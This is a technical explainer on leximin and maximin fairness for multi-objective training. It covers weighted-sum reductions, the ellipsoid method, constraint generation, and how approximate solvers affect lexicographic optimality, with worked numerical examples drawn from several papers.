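The last run maximizes the plain sum, because at step n the n smallest values are all of them. At that step, leximin differs from the utilitarian rule only in the constraints set by the earlier runs. The runs must happen one after another, since each run's constraints depend on the levels reached in the previous ones. Developers can start each run from the policy they have just trained, because it already meets the next step's constraints.

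The constraints apply to averages, so developers have to measure every group's average throughout a run. They can't name the lowest groups in advance because the order may change during training. Sampling error can also make a constraint impossible to meet. If the best possible lowest average is 3 but the first run's policy seems to score 3.1, the second run has a constraint that no policy can satisfy. Developers would have to relax the requirement slightly.

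Language models can be trained with constraints, and Huang and colleagues' safety experiment used one. Leximin needs more constraints, on sums over changing sets of objectives. In their 2024 paper on lotteries, Hartman and colleagues describe an existing algorithm that approximately solves step 1 for dividing indivisible goods. The algorithm doesn't work from step 2 onwards, and their own attempts to design approximate solvers for the later steps failed on several NP-hard problems. An ordinary training run, which takes weights but no constraints, doesn't solve these steps directly either.

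### Shortcuts

Śliwiński proposes two ways to keep the problem small. One replaces the earlier constraints with a separate floor for each objective. After step t, each objective must stay at or above its current value or the t-th smallest value, whichever is lower. For example, if a policy scores (3, 5, 7) after step 2, the floors are 3, 5 and 5. Floors are much easier to train with than sums over changing sets, because each floor applies to a single named objective.

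Floors can rule out the leximin solution when mixing isn't possible. Suppose the options are (1, 2, 5) and (2, 1, 9), which tie on their two smallest values, and step 2 happens to return the first. Its floors are 1, 2 and 2, which exclude the second option even though leximin prefers it. If mixing is possible, an even mixture of the two gives (1.5, 1.5, 7), whose smallest value is higher than either option's, so neither would survive an exact run of step 1. In general, policies that reach the best possible t smallest values must do so on the same objectives, apart from ties, because otherwise a mixture would do better. For mixtures of policies, any loss from using floors therefore comes only from inexact runs.

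Śliwiński's other shortcut skips levels, for example by using only every second or every fourth sum. The extreme version, which Ogryczak and colleagues call a very rough approximation, first maximises the lowest value, then maximises the average while keeping the lowest value fixed. Of the ways to extend maximin training, this needs the least extra computation, with one more run however many objectives there are, and an exact solution is always Pareto optimal. But it isn't leximin. Among the three options it selects b, because b's total of 15 is higher than a's 13, and this leaves two groups at 3 when only one has to be.

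## Is a solver for weighted sums enough for leximin?

A solver for weighted sums is enough for leximin if the result can be a mixture of policies. From its second step on, leximin requires constraints on sums of the lowest objective values, but an ordinary training run accepts only weights. The method handles these constraints by calling the solver many times with different weights and then working out how often to use each policy. The difficulty is that each of these many calls is a training run.

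### Maximin as a linear programme

Kawase and Sumita (2020), in *On the Max-Min Fair Stochastic Allocation of Indivisible Goods*, showed how to do this for maximin. They allocate goods by lottery so that the smallest expected value anyone receives is as large as possible. In their simplest example, one item is worth 2 to one person and 3 to another. Every fixed allocation leaves someone with nothing, but a lottery that gives the item to the first person with probability 3/5, and otherwise to the second, gives each an expected value of 6/5.

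To find such a lottery in general, let p_s be the probability of option s and let v be the lowest expected value. Dividing every probability by v gives new variables q_s = p_s/v, and the problem becomes

minimise Σ_s q_s subject to Σ_s q_s f_i(s) ≥ 1 for every objective i.

The smallest possible total is 1/V, where V is the maximin value. This programme has one variable for every option, usually far too many to list. Its dual has only one variable for each objective, a weight c_i:

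maximise c_1 + … + c_n subject to Σ_i c_i f_i(s) ≤ 1 for every option s, with no c_i negative.

There are too many constraints to list, but a single solver call checks all of them. The solver finds the option with the largest Σ_i c_i f_i(s). If that option scores 1 or less, every constraint holds. Otherwise, that option's constraint is violated. In the example, the constraints are 2c_1 ≤ 1 and 3c_2 ≤ 1. The largest possible c_1 + c_2 is 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6, which is 1 divided by 6/5, as expected.

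Kawase and Sumita also prove that if an imperfect solver always reaches at least a fraction α of the best weighted sum, the lottery reaches at least a fraction α of V.

### From leximin down to one weighted sum

Hartman and colleagues (2024) extend this method to leximin. They replace the leximin problem with an easier one, and repeat this step until a single solver call is enough.

The outer loop is the algorithm with sums from the previous section, which maximises S_t(x), the sum of the t smallest values, at step t. Hartman and colleagues couldn't find an approximate solver for each step, so they use something weaker, which they call a shallow solver. It requires that no objective value is negative and that one option scores zero on every objective. Its result must be at least as good as every allowed mixture that gives this zero option a probability of 1 − α or more, but it can be much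 worse than other mixtures.

To build a shallow solver, they guess the level z_t and narrow the guess down by repeated halving. The previous step's solution gives a lower limit. One solver call with equal weights, divided by α, gives an upper limit. For each guess, they need to know whether any mixture can reach it, so they calculate how much probability it would take:

minimise Σ_s x_s subject to S_ℓ(x) ≥ z_1 + … + z_ℓ for every ℓ ≤ t, with no x_s negative.

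The x_s don't have to add up to 1 here. If the minimum is 1 or less, the guess is achievable, and any leftover probability goes to the zero option. If the minimum is above 1, no mixture reaches the guess.

The three options from earlier, a = (3, 5, 5), b = (3, 3, 9) and c = (2, 9, 9), have a maximin value of 3. Raising every objective to at least z_1 requires a total probability of z_1/3. With α = 0.9, the calculated total can be too high by a factor of up to 1/0.9. A guess of 2.9 requires 0.97, but the calculation might give 1.07, which is above 1, so the guess would be wrongly rejected. A guess of 2.7 requires 0.9, and the calculation gives at most 1, so it always passes. The first level is therefore at least 2.7, apart from the small error left when the halving stops.

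The constraints on S_ℓ become linear with the thresholds and shortfalls of programme P3. The programme still has a variable for every option, so Hartman and colleagues turn to its dual, as Kawase and Sumita did. For each level ℓ, the dual has a price q_ℓ, and for each objective i a share v_(ℓ,i) of that price:

maximise Σ_ℓ q_ℓ · (z_1 + … + z_ℓ), subject to
Σ_i c_i f_i(s) ≤ 1 for every option s, where c_i = v_(1,i) + … + v_(t,i), and
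v_(ℓ,1) + … + v_(ℓ,n) ≥ ℓ · q_ℓ and 0 ≤ v_(ℓ,i) ≤ q_ℓ for every ℓ and i.

The limits on the shares reflect what each level measures. Level 1 can put all of q_1 on a single objective. Level 2 must distribute at least 2q_2, with at most q_2 on each objective, so it always covers at least two. An objective's weight c_i is the sum of its shares over all levels. As before, one solver call with these weights checks the constraints for all the options at once.

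The ellipsoid method uses these checks to find the best prices. It keeps an ellipsoid that contains the best prices and tests the point at its centre. If the solver returns an option that breaks a constraint, the method discards the half of the ellipsoid on the wrong side of that constraint. If the centre passes, the method discards the half with lower dual values. Either way, it then draws a smaller ellipsoid around what remains and repeats. At the end, a small linear programme over only the options that broke a constraint along the way gives the probabilities of the mixture.

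In training, an option is a policy, and a solver call is a training run with the reward Σ_i c_i r_i. Developers keep the policies whose weighted sums exceeded 1, and the last linear programme uses only these policies' average scores.

### Why the factor survives every step

Hartman and colleagues' main theorem states that if the solver is an α-approximation, the result is a mixture x with

f(x) ⪰ α · f(y) for every mixture y,

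where ⪰ means "ranks at least as high under leximin". The number of calls is polynomial in the size of the problem. With an exact solver, the mixture is leximin-optimal. This is one of several definitions of approximate leximin, and a fairly weak one.

The factor α counts only once because the same scaled-down mixtures serve as the standard at every step. With ten objectives and α = 0.9, the guarantee is 0.9 rather than 0.9 to the tenth power, which is about 0.35. To prove the guarantee, suppose that α · f(y) ranked above f(x) for some mixture y. Multiplying the probability of every option in y by α and giving the rest to the zero option produces a mixture y′ with values exactly α · f(y). A shallow solver has to match y′. Let k be the first position at which the sorted values of y′ exceed those of x. The two agree before position k, so y′ meets every constraint of step k. It also has a larger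 S_k than x, and x already reaches the level that step k found. The shallow solver therefore missed a better mixture that it had to match, which is a contradiction.

A shallow solver's result can still be far below the best at a single step. In an example from the paper, the options are (10, 10), (0, 1,000) and the zero option, with α = 0.9. In step 1, the solver may use the first option 90% of the time and the zero option otherwise, which gives values of (9, 9). It may return the same mixture in step 2, even though replacing the zero option with the second option would give (9, 109). The theorem allows (9, 9) because it is 90% of the exact leximin solution, (10, 10).

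The theorem covers only multiplicative errors, so an additive error must first be converted. Suppose each run comes within ε of the best weighted sum when the weights add up to 1. The best weighted sum is never below V, so the run reaches at least a fraction 1 − ε/V of it, and the theorem applies with α = 1 − ε/V. If ε is 0.5, α is 0.9 when V is 5 but only 0.5 when V is 1.

Suppose an extra item adds less value to a large bundle than to a small one (economists call such values submodular). A simple algorithm reaches at least half of the best weighted sum, so the reduction gives a 0.5-approximation to leximin. A randomised algorithm reaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, with high probability, and the reduction preserves that factor. No fast method can do better unless P = NP, as Kawase and Sumita prove for maximin.

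### A Learner and an Auditor

*Lexicographically Fair Learning* reaches lexifairness, the version of leximin for group error rates, through a game. Write L_k(h) for the error of model h on group k. Level j looks for the smallest η_j such that the errors of any j groups add up to at most η_j, while the limits η_1 to η_(j−1) from earlier levels still hold. Combining the objective with the constraints gives the Lagrangian

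η_j + Σ_F λ_F · (Σ_(k in F) L_k(h) − η_|F|),

where F runs over all sets of 1 to j groups. One player, the Learner, chooses h and η_j to make this small. The other, the Auditor, chooses the weights λ_F to make it large. No λ_F can be negative, and their total can't exceed a number B.

The Auditor needs to check only j of the exponentially many sets F, because for each size r, the r groups with the highest errors have the largest total error. It sorts the groups by error, compares each of these j totals with its limit, and puts all of B on the set that exceeds its limit by the most. If no set exceeds its limit, all the weights are zero. For example, suppose three groups have errors of 30%, 25% and 10%, and the limits are 28% for any one group and 50% for any two combined. The first group exceeds its limit by 2 points and the first two together exceed theirs by 5, so the Auditor puts all the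 weight on the pair.

The Learner's problem splits into two parts. The first is the weighted-sum problem of finding the model h with the lowest weighted error Σ_k w_k L_k(h), where w_k is the total weight of the sets that contain group k. In the example, groups 1 and 2 get equal weight and group 3 gets none. The second is choosing η_j, which is multiplied by 1 minus the total weight the Auditor puts on sets of size j. If that total exceeds 1, the factor is negative and the Learner gains by raising η_j. Otherwise the Learner gains by lowering it.

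The roles in the maximin game are reversed here. The Auditor gives best responses, and the Learner has to avoid overreacting to the latest one. For models whose loss is convex in their parameters, such as linear regression, the Learner takes one gradient step per round. For classifiers, the Learner adds up the weights from all past rounds, adds random noise to the loss of each training example, and uses the solver to find the classifier with the lowest total loss. It repeats this many times with fresh noise and plays the resulting mixture of classifiers.

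As in the maximin game, the guarantee applies to the average over all rounds. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* proves that if neither player could gain more than ν by deviating from the average moves, η_j is at most 2ν above the best value that the earlier limits allow. The model then exceeds any limit by at most (j · L_M + 2ν)/B, where L_M is the largest possible loss. A larger B therefore enforces the limits more strictly but takes more rounds.

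The regression algorithm is efficient even in the worst case if the loss is convex and the set of models is convex, closed and bounded. The classification algorithm works with any family of classifiers of finite VC dimension (a measure of how many different labellings the family can produce), but it is efficient only if its solver is efficient.

Some features of the method suit language models. The groups can overlap, so one person can count as both a young user and a Spanish speaker. The finished model can also be used without information about which groups a user belongs to. If that information were available, developers could train a separate model for each group, and the trade-offs between groups would disappear.

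Applying the method to rewards requires reversing the signs. The Auditor sorts the objectives by their current averages and finds the number r for which the sum of the r lowest falls furthest below its required total. The next update then weights those r objectives equally. With gradient steps, each level takes a single run with changing weights instead of many complete runs. But a neural network's loss isn't convex in its parameters, so the theorem doesn't apply. The convex version also averages the parameters from all rounds into one model, and with neural networks, that model may behave nothing like the ones averaged. Developers would again need a mixture of the policies from different rounds.

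### How many training runs?

For their reduction, Hartman and colleagues count at most

n · (1 + log U · E)

solver calls, where log U is the number of halvings for each level and E is the largest number of ellipsoid steps per guess. They don't give E as a number. *The Complexity of Continuous Contract Design over Polymatroids* (2026) uses the ellipsoid method for another problem and proves a limit of about

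2d² · log(2d^(3/2) · R/δ)

steps, where d is the number of variables and R/δ is the range of values divided by the required accuracy. If a similar limit holds for the prices, we can make a rough estimate. With three objectives, the levels have 4, 8 and 12 price variables. At an accuracy of one part in a thousand, that allows about 310, 1,370 and 3,260 steps per guess. With ten halvings per level, the total is almost 50,000 calls. For ten objectives, the same calculation gives about 13 million.

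These are upper limits, and some ellipsoid steps need no training because the centre breaks one of the constraints on the dual variables. Even so, there are far too many runs to be practical. At 15 hours per run, as in Huang and colleagues' experiment, 50,000 runs would take one graphics processor about 85 years.

Unreliable runs increase the number of solver calls needed. Suppose a run reaches the factor α with probability p and otherwise returns an arbitrary policy. The reduction still produces a proper mixture, but one bad run can spoil its quality. Hartman and colleagues therefore repeat each call several times and keep the policy with the highest weighted sum. If p = 0.9, developers would have to repeat each of 50,000 calls six times to succeed overall with the same probability.

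The classification version of the lexifairness algorithm needs even more computation in the worst case. For three separate groups of 1,000 examples each, a tolerance of 0.1 and a confidence of 95%, the paper's formulas give about 100 billion rounds for the first level, with some 500 million solver calls in each. The regression version needs about 230,000 gradient steps for the first level and almost 15 million by the third, if the largest loss is 1 and the product of the loss's steepest slope and the width of the parameter set is also 1.

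Neither theorem therefore offers a practical way to train a large model; one would need a different search method. The theorems do show that, in principle, leximin over mixtures is not fundamentally harder than maximising weighted sums.

### Building a list of policies

*In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026), which is about sharing payments among creators, calls the ellipsoid method "inefficient to run in practice". It describes constraint generation as a popular alternative that lacks a polynomial guarantee. To apply constraint generation to leximin, developers would keep a list of the policies trained so far and use a small linear programme to find the best mixture of them. The programme's dual values give the weights for training the next policy. If the new policy has a higher weighted sum than every policy on the list, developers add it and run the linear programme again.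 If not, no policy can improve the current level.

For the three options a, b and c, four runs can be enough.

| Run | Weights | Result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 1) | c = (2, 9, 9) | The best lowest value on the list is 2 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | b = (3, 3, 9) | The lowest value rises to 3, and nothing scores higher on objective 1 |
| 3 | (6, 1, 0) | a = (3, 5, 5) | The sum of the two lowest values rises from 6 to 8 |
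| 4 | (12, 2, 1) | a, b and c tie at 51 | Nothing improves on a at level 2 or level 3 |

The weights in run 3 come from the linear programme over b and c. Both have a weighted sum of 21, while a has 23, so the run finds a. In run 4, the weights (12, 2, 1) are the sum of (1, 1, 1) for level 3, (1, 1, 0) for level 2 and (10, 0, 0) for level 1. For any mixture x, this means that

S_3(x) + S_2(x) + 10 · S_1(x) ≤ 12f_1(x) + 2f_2(x) + f_3(x) ≤ 51.

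A mixture that keeps the earlier levels has S_1 ≥ 3 and S_2 ≥ 8, so its total is at most 51 − 30 − 8 = 13, which a reaches. The last run therefore gives developers no new policy that they need, but its result proves that the search is complete.

This search saves runs because every policy stays on the list for all later levels, and because the linear programme finds each level's value directly instead of guessing it. However, a language model has a continuous range of policies, so the list could grow long. The stopping rule will also end the search too early if a run at the right weights trains badly. A developer with three or four objectives could still try this with a small model and see how quickly the levels stop rising.

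### Negative rewards and the zero option

Hartman and colleagues' theorem requires non-negative values, and they leave the case of negative values open. Reward models often give negative scores. With exact training, developers can add the same constant to every objective to make the values non-negative. With approximate training, the constant weakens the guarantee. If developers add 10 to every objective, a value of 5 becomes 15. An approximation factor of 0.9 guarantees 13.5, which is 3.5 on the original scale, or 70% of the original value.

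The zero option doesn't require developers to train a policy that fails at everything. It only holds probability that the linear programme didn't need, so developers can give that probability to any real policy without lowering any objective.

### What a KL penalty does to the later levels

The reduction requires a solver that accepts weights of any size. Larger weights weaken a KL penalty, so developers should rescale the weights to add up to 1 before each run. Each objective then becomes its average reward minus the penalty.

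This creates a more serious problem, because leximin on the penalised objectives always selects the same policy as maximin. The penalty removes ties, as it did in the maximin game, so only one policy remains after the first level and the later levels have no effect.

Subtracting a penalty from each objective can make leximin reject a change that lowers none of the actual rewards. Suppose objective 1 is 2 under every policy, and training could raise objective 2 from 5 to 8 at a penalty of 0.1. The penalised values would change from (2, 5) to (1.9, 7.9), and leximin would reject the change because the lowest value falls.

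Developers could instead apply leximin to the average rewards and set a fixed limit on the KL divergence. In this example, the second level would then raise objective 2 as intended. But if raising the lowest objective uses up the whole limit, the first level again leaves only one policy. For later levels to have any effect, developers would then have to let the lowest objective fall slightly below its maximum.

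### Serving the mixture

The ellipsoid method may collect thousands of policies, but the final mixture needs few of them. Kawase and Sumita point out that, by Carathéodory's theorem, n + 1 policies are always enough to produce any achievable set of averages for n objectives. With three objectives, developers would have to keep at most four policies.

If the solver is exact, each policy in the mixture is also Pareto optimal, so no user gets a policy that another one beats on every objective. A policy can still be very lopsided. In an even mixture of policies that score (4, 0) and (0, 4), both are Pareto optimal, but every answer comes from a policy that scores zero on one objective.

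Hartman and colleagues don't know whether a weighted-sum solver can help find the best single option when mixing isn't possible. This gap matters when allocating goods, because the family that loses the lottery can't receive an average. It matters less for a language model, because developers can train a single model to imitate the mixture, as described earlier.

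## How much does an inexact solver distort a leximin solution?

Training runs are never exact, so each level of a leximin computation ends a little below the best possible value. Published results on how this affects the final policy are all correct, but they reach different conclusions because they define a small error differently. Such an error is harder to define for a list of sorted values than for a single number. Hartman and colleagues proved in 2023 that a small solver error leads to a small error in the leximin solution, however many objectives there are. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* and Abernethy and colleagues give examples in which an arbitrarily small error greatly changes the value of one objective.

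### Two definitions that fail

Suppose the leximin solution has values (1, 2, 3) and we accept an error of 10%. Under the obvious definition, we would accept any solution whose sorted values are at least 90% of these, such as (0.9, 1.8, 2.7). Hartman and colleagues point out that (0.9, 1000, 1000) might also be available, which has the same lowest value as (0.9, 1.8, 2.7) but far higher values for the other two. If we accept 0.9 as the lowest value, we have no reason to settle for 1.8 as the next.

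We could instead recalculate the targets after each concession. The best possible lowest value is 1, so a solution must reach 0.9. Among the solutions that do, the best second-smallest value is 1,000, so the second value must reach 900, and the third target is set the same way. This definition rejects (0.9, 1.8, 2.7), as we wanted, but it also wrongly rejects the exact leximin solution, (1, 2, 3), because 2 is less than 900.

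### Comparing a solution with its rivals

The definition that Hartman and colleagues adopt compares a solution only with rivals that do at least as well at the lower positions. Solution y is (α, ε)-preferred to x if, at some position k,

σ_j(y) ≥ σ_j(x) for every j < k, and σ_k(y) > (σ_k(x) + ε)/α.

The second condition means that σ_k(x) is too low to be an (α, ε)-approximation of σ_k(y). A solution is approximately leximin-optimal if no available solution is (α, ε)-preferred to it.

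In the example, let α = 0.9 and ε = 0. The exact solution (1, 2, 3) passes because (0.9, 1000, 1000) has a smaller lowest value and so isn't a valid rival at the second position. (0.9, 1000, 1000) also passes, because the exact solution's lowest value of 1 is not more than 0.9/0.9 = 1. But (0.9, 1.8, 2.7) fails because (0.9, 1000, 1000) matches its lowest value and greatly exceeds its second.

A larger tolerance lets more solutions pass. Suppose three options have sorted values (1, 10, 15), (1, 40, 60) and (2, 20, 30). With no error allowed, only the leximin solution, (2, 20, 30), passes. At α = 0.5, (1, 40, 60) also passes, because its lowest value is half the best possible and no option with a lowest value of 1 or more has a higher second value. (1, 10, 15) still fails because its second value is only a quarter of 40, but it passes at α = 0.25.

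The exact leximin solution satisfies the definition at every tolerance, and it is the only solution that does when α = 1 and ε = 0. The lowest value of any solution that satisfies the definition is an (α, ε)-approximation of the best possible lowest value, so any such solution is also an approximate maximin solution.

The idea builds on earlier work on choosing representative committees and consumer panels. Henzinger, Peale and colleagues (2022), in *Leximax Approximations and Representative Cohort Selection*, note that an exact leximin choice can depend heavily on small changes in some groups' utilities. They propose approximate versions that allow an additive error, and Hartman and colleagues extend one of these to multiplicative errors. If each group's utility is linear in the choice of candidates, Henzinger and colleagues can find an exact or approximate leximin lottery over candidates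 in polynomial time. Finding the best single cohort without a lottery is NP-hard.

### What an approximate solver guarantees

Programme P1 maximises the t-th smallest value at step t, subject to the levels already reached. If its solver is an (α, ε)-approximation at every step, the final solution is approximately leximin-optimal with the same α and ε. Otherwise, another solution would be preferred at some position k. That solution would also meet the constraints of step k, and its value there would be higher than the solver's error allows.

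For programmes P2 and P3, which constrain sums of the smallest values instead, Hartman and colleagues prove a slightly weaker guarantee. The final solution is approximately leximin-optimal with factors

α′ = α²/(1 − α + α²) and ε′ = ε/(1 − α + α²).

| Solver's α | Guaranteed α′ | Factor by which ε grows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 1.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.890 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 1.33 |

The number of objectives doesn't appear in either formula. The multiplicative loss, 1 − α, and the additive error, ε, grow by the same factor, which is never more than 4/3. A developer who wants a guarantee of 0.9 needs a solver with α of about 0.909. If the solver has only an additive error, that error doesn't grow.

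Hartman and colleagues use a small example to show that this algorithm cannot avoid some loss. The two objectives are non-negative numbers x_1 and x_2, with x_1 ≤ 100 and x_1 + x_2 ≤ 200. The leximin solution is (100, 100). A solver with α = 0.9 could produce the following run.

1. The best possible lowest value is 100. The solver returns 90, so z_1 = 90.
2. The second step maximises the sum of both values minus 90, while neither value falls below 90. The best possible result is 200 − 90 = 110. The solver returns 99, with the solution (94.5, 94.5).

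The solution (94.5, 105.5) is also available. It has the same lowest value, and its second value is higher than 94.5/0.9 = 105, so (94.5, 94.5) is not approximately leximin-optimal at α = 0.9. The solution (94.5, 94.5) is approximately optimal only for α up to 94.5/105.5, or about 0.8957, which is close to the 0.8901 that the theorem guarantees.

The solution (94.5, 94.5) fails the test at α = 0.9 even though it reaches 94.5% of the exact leximin solution on both objectives. The solution (90, 99) passes, although it has the same total and ranks lower under leximin. With a lowest value of 90, the second value can reach at most 110, and 99 is exactly 90% of that. With a lowest value of 94.5, the second can reach at most 105.5, and 94.5 is just under 90% of that. A solution can therefore fail the test because it did better at an earlier position.

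To apply the theorem, developers have to measure the solver's error on each step's own value rather than on the total. At step 2 of the example, a training run that reaches 90% of the best total gets 180 out of 200. The step's own value is then 180 − 90 = 90, which is 82% of the best possible 110, so 90% accuracy on the total is not enough for α = 0.9. An additive error is the same on both quantities, so a run that ends 2 points below the best total also ends 2 points below the best value for the step.

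### Why the error doesn't build up

Let x now be the final solution. Write D_k for the amount by which the sum of its k smallest values exceeds the levels recorded in the first k steps:

D_k = S_k(x) − (z_1 + … + z_k).

The constraints ensure that D_k is never negative. In the example, D_1 = 94.5 − 90 = 4.5. This surplus makes the guarantee for sums weaker than the one for P1.

Since x meets the constraints of every step, the solver could have returned it at step k, where its value would have been D_(k−1) + σ_k(x). The level z_k that the solver did return must be at least α times this value, minus ε. Therefore

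D_k ≤ (1 − α)(D_(k−1) + σ_k(x)) + ε.

Only a fraction 1 − α of each surplus carries over to the next step. With α = 0.9, a surplus of 10 adds at most 1 to the next surplus, 0.1 to the one after that, and so on. Adding up these shrinking contributions, and using the fact that earlier sorted values are no larger than σ_k(x), gives

D_(k−1) ≤ ((1 − α)σ_k(x) + ε)/α.

This limit holds after any number of steps, which explains why the number of objectives doesn't matter.

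Now take a rival y that does at least as well as x at the first k − 1 positions. It meets the constraints of step k too, and its value there is at least D_(k−1) + σ_k(y). The solver's level z_k was at most D_(k−1) + σ_k(x), so no allowed solution can have a value above (D_(k−1) + σ_k(x) + ε)/α. It follows that

σ_k(y) ≤ (σ_k(x) + ε + (1 − α)D_(k−1))/α.

Without the surplus, this would be the same guarantee as for P1. Substituting the limit on D_(k−1) makes the right-hand side (σ_k(x) + ε′)/α′, as the theorem states. In the example, the right-hand side is (94.5 + 0.1 × 4.5)/0.9 = 105.5, which equals the second value of the rival (94.5, 105.5).

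### Runs that sometimes fail

The theorem requires every step to succeed, but a training run can end far from the best policy. Hartman and colleagues also consider a solver that meets its (α, ε)-guarantee only with probability p. If the steps succeed or fail independently, all n succeed with probability p^n. With p = 0.95 and ten objectives, that is about 0.60.

Repeating each step and keeping the best result helps here too. With two runs per step, a step fails only if both runs fail, which has a probability of 0.05² = 0.0025. All ten steps then succeed with a probability of about 97.5%, using 20 runs in total. Three runs per step raise this to about 99.9%. These figures hold only if the runs fail independently. If a run fails because the learning rate is too high, another run with new random numbers will probably fail too.

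A late failure also does less damage than an early one. The guarantee for position k depends only on steps 1 to k, so if step 8 fails, the guarantee for the seven lowest positions still holds. With p = 0.95, the first three steps all succeed about 86% of the time, even without repetition.

Hartman and colleagues assume that a run always meets the earlier constraints, even when its result is poor. A real training run may miss each constraint slightly, say by up to v. In the algorithm with sums, the constraints use the levels recorded at the end of each step, so the final solution falls at most v below any of them. If developers instead set the constraints from the previous policy's values, as in the variant that Abernethy and colleagues analyse, each run could lose another v. After ten steps, the lowest objective could have fallen by 9v.

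### A small slack and a large change

*Lexicographically Fair Learning* gives an example with three groups and two classifiers, h_1 and h_2. The values are error rates, so lower is better, and τ is a small positive number. The classifiers can also be mixed at random.

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h_1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Even mixture of h_1 and h_2 | 0.5 + τ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
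| h_2 | 0.5 + 2τ | 0 | 0.5 |

Lexifairness selects h_1, because any chance of using h_2 raises the highest error above 0.5. Suppose the first level is slightly inexact and sets the limit on the highest error at 0.5 + τ, which allows mixtures that use h_2 up to half the time. The second level then minimizes the second-highest error, which leads to the even mixture. However small τ is, the third-highest error is now 0.25, compared with 0 in the exact solution.

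The obvious definition of approximate lexifairness requires each sorted error to be within a small tolerance of the corresponding error in the exact solution. The even mixture fails this test badly at the third position, but it is not clearly worse than h_1. Compared with h_1, it lowers group 2's error by 0.25, raises group 3's by 0.25, and barely changes group 1's. Someone who wants to help the groups with the highest errors might well prefer the mixture, since it halves the second-highest error.

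For a fixed pair of classifiers, the solution approaches the exact one as the solver becomes more accurate. Let τ = 0.001, and suppose the first level allows a highest error s above the minimum, where s is at most 0.001. The mixture can then use h_2 with probability s/0.002, which gives a third-highest error of 250s. This is 0.25 at s = 0.001 and 0.0025 at s = 0.00001. The solver's error has to be much smaller than τ, but developers don't know in advance how small a gap like τ might be.

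The paper's repaired definition gives each level its own slack, from zero to the tolerance τ. At each level in turn, it keeps the models whose error is within that slack of the lowest error among the remaining models. A model is approximately lexifair if, for some choice of slacks, its error at every level exceeds the lowest remaining error by at most the slack plus τ. h_1 passes if every slack is zero, and the even mixture passes if the slack at the first level is τ.

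The obvious definition sets all the slacks to zero when it calculates the targets, so it rejects the even mixture. The second failed attempt in Hartman and colleagues' paper uses the full slack at every level, so it can reject the exact solution. The word "some" in the repaired definition allows any slacks from zero to the full amount, so every model that passes the obvious definition also passes the repaired one.

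The paper's Learner and Auditor algorithm is designed to satisfy a convex version of this definition, which uses sums of the highest errors. The two versions are equivalent when the tolerance is zero, but the paper leaves open their exact relationship when the tolerance is nonzero.

### Lexicographic stability

Abernethy and colleagues ask when a more accurate solver is sure to bring the result closer to the exact leximin solution x*. They measure the distance by lexicographic distortion, the largest amount by which any sorted value of the result falls below the value at the same rank for x*. Values above those of x* don't count against the result.

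A set of objective vectors is lexicographically stable if, for every positive number d, there is a positive ε such that the distortion is less than d whenever the solver comes within ε of the best value at every step. For such a set, developers can get as close as they like to leximin by making the solver accurate enough, but the definition doesn't specify how accurate it must be.

They prove that every convex polytope is stable. A convex polytope is the set of all mixtures of a finite list of points, so mixing a finite number of trained policies gives a stable problem. The pair of classifiers h_1 and h_2 is also stable for any fixed τ. The paper on lexifairness uses a different pair for each τ, whereas a single unstable set causes trouble for every positive solver error.

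Abernethy and colleagues give a convex, closed and bounded set that is unstable. Its first objective x_1 lies between −1 and 0, x_2 and x_3 lie between 0 and 1, and

x_2² ≤ (−x_1)(1 − x_3).

The leximin solution is (0, 0, 1). The highest possible value of x_1 is 0, and when x_1 is 0, x_2 must also be 0 and x_3 can be as high as 1.

Now suppose the first step returns −0.0001 instead of 0 and the later steps are exact. The small loss on x_1 allows x_2 to rise to almost 0.01, but only if x_3 is close to zero. The second step maximises the smaller of x_2 and x_3, which leads to about (−0.0001, 0.00995, 0.00995), so the third value falls from 1 to less than 0.01. A smaller error in the first step makes this worse. If that step returns −0.00000001, the third value falls to about 0.0001, whereas an exact first step would give 1.

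(In Abernethy and colleagues' own calculation, the solver also makes an error at the second step. For any ε between 0 and 1, it can return (−ε², ε/2, 0.75), so the third value remains a quarter below its exact level no matter how small ε is.)

The square in the constraint causes the trouble. A loss of 0.0001 on the first objective allows a gain of nearly 0.01 on the second, about 100 times as much. A loss of 0.00000001 allows a gain of nearly 0.0001, about 10,000 times as much. This ratio grows without limit as the loss shrinks. On a polytope, the ratio always has a limit because the sides are flat, although that limit can be very large.

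The proof for polytopes is by contradiction. If a polytope were unstable, some sequence of results with smaller and smaller solver errors would approach a solution other than x*. That solution would leave room to raise some objective without lowering the ones below it. On a polytope, solutions close to it must have nearly as much room, but the results in the sequence have almost none, because the solver comes within ε of the best value at each step. This argument fails on the curved set. There, the results (−ε², ε/2, 0.75) approach (0, 0, 0.75), which can be improved to (0, 0, 1), but the third value of each result can't be raised without lowering a smaller one.

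For a language model with a finite set of prompts and a maximum answer length, every policy is a mixture of finitely many policies that always give the same answer to the same prompt. The possible objective vectors therefore form a polytope. A limit on the KL divergence can give the set a curved boundary, and the theorem then no longer applies, though the problem may still be stable. Without mixing, much simpler sets can be unstable, such as one that Abernethy and colleagues construct from two line segments that share an endpoint.

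### One solution under three definitions

Abernethy and colleagues discuss the apparent contradiction with Hartman and colleagues in an appendix, and trace it to the two papers' different definitions of closeness. They also prove that the algorithm can return a solution x with tolerance ε exactly when, at every position k, σ_k(x) is within ε of the best value among solutions that do at least as well as x at the earlier positions. This is the same condition as Hartman and colleagues' definition with α = 1, so the solutions the algorithm can return are exactly those that Hartman and colleagues count as approximately optimal. Abernethy and colleagues show that some of these solutions can be far from x*.

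In their 2024 paper, Hartman and colleagues adapt the appendix's example to compare three definitions, with α = 0.9 and four available solutions.

- Element-wise: every sorted value is at least 90% of the exact solution's. This is Abernethy and colleagues' measure, adapted to multiplicative errors.
- Rival-based: no solution is (0.9, 0)-preferred, as in the 2023 paper.
- Scaled: the solution ranks at least as high under leximin as 0.9 times the values of any other solution.

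| Sorted values | Element-wise | Rival-based | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 100) | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| (9, 9, 90) | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| (9, 50, 50) | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| (8, 1000, 1000) | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The exact leximin solution is (10, 10, 100). The solution (9, 50, 50) fails the element-wise definition because its highest value, 50, is below 90% of 100. It passes the rival-based definition, under which the exact solution isn't a valid rival at the third position because its second value is only 10. It also passes the scaled definition because its lowest value equals 0.9 × 10 and its second value is well above 9.

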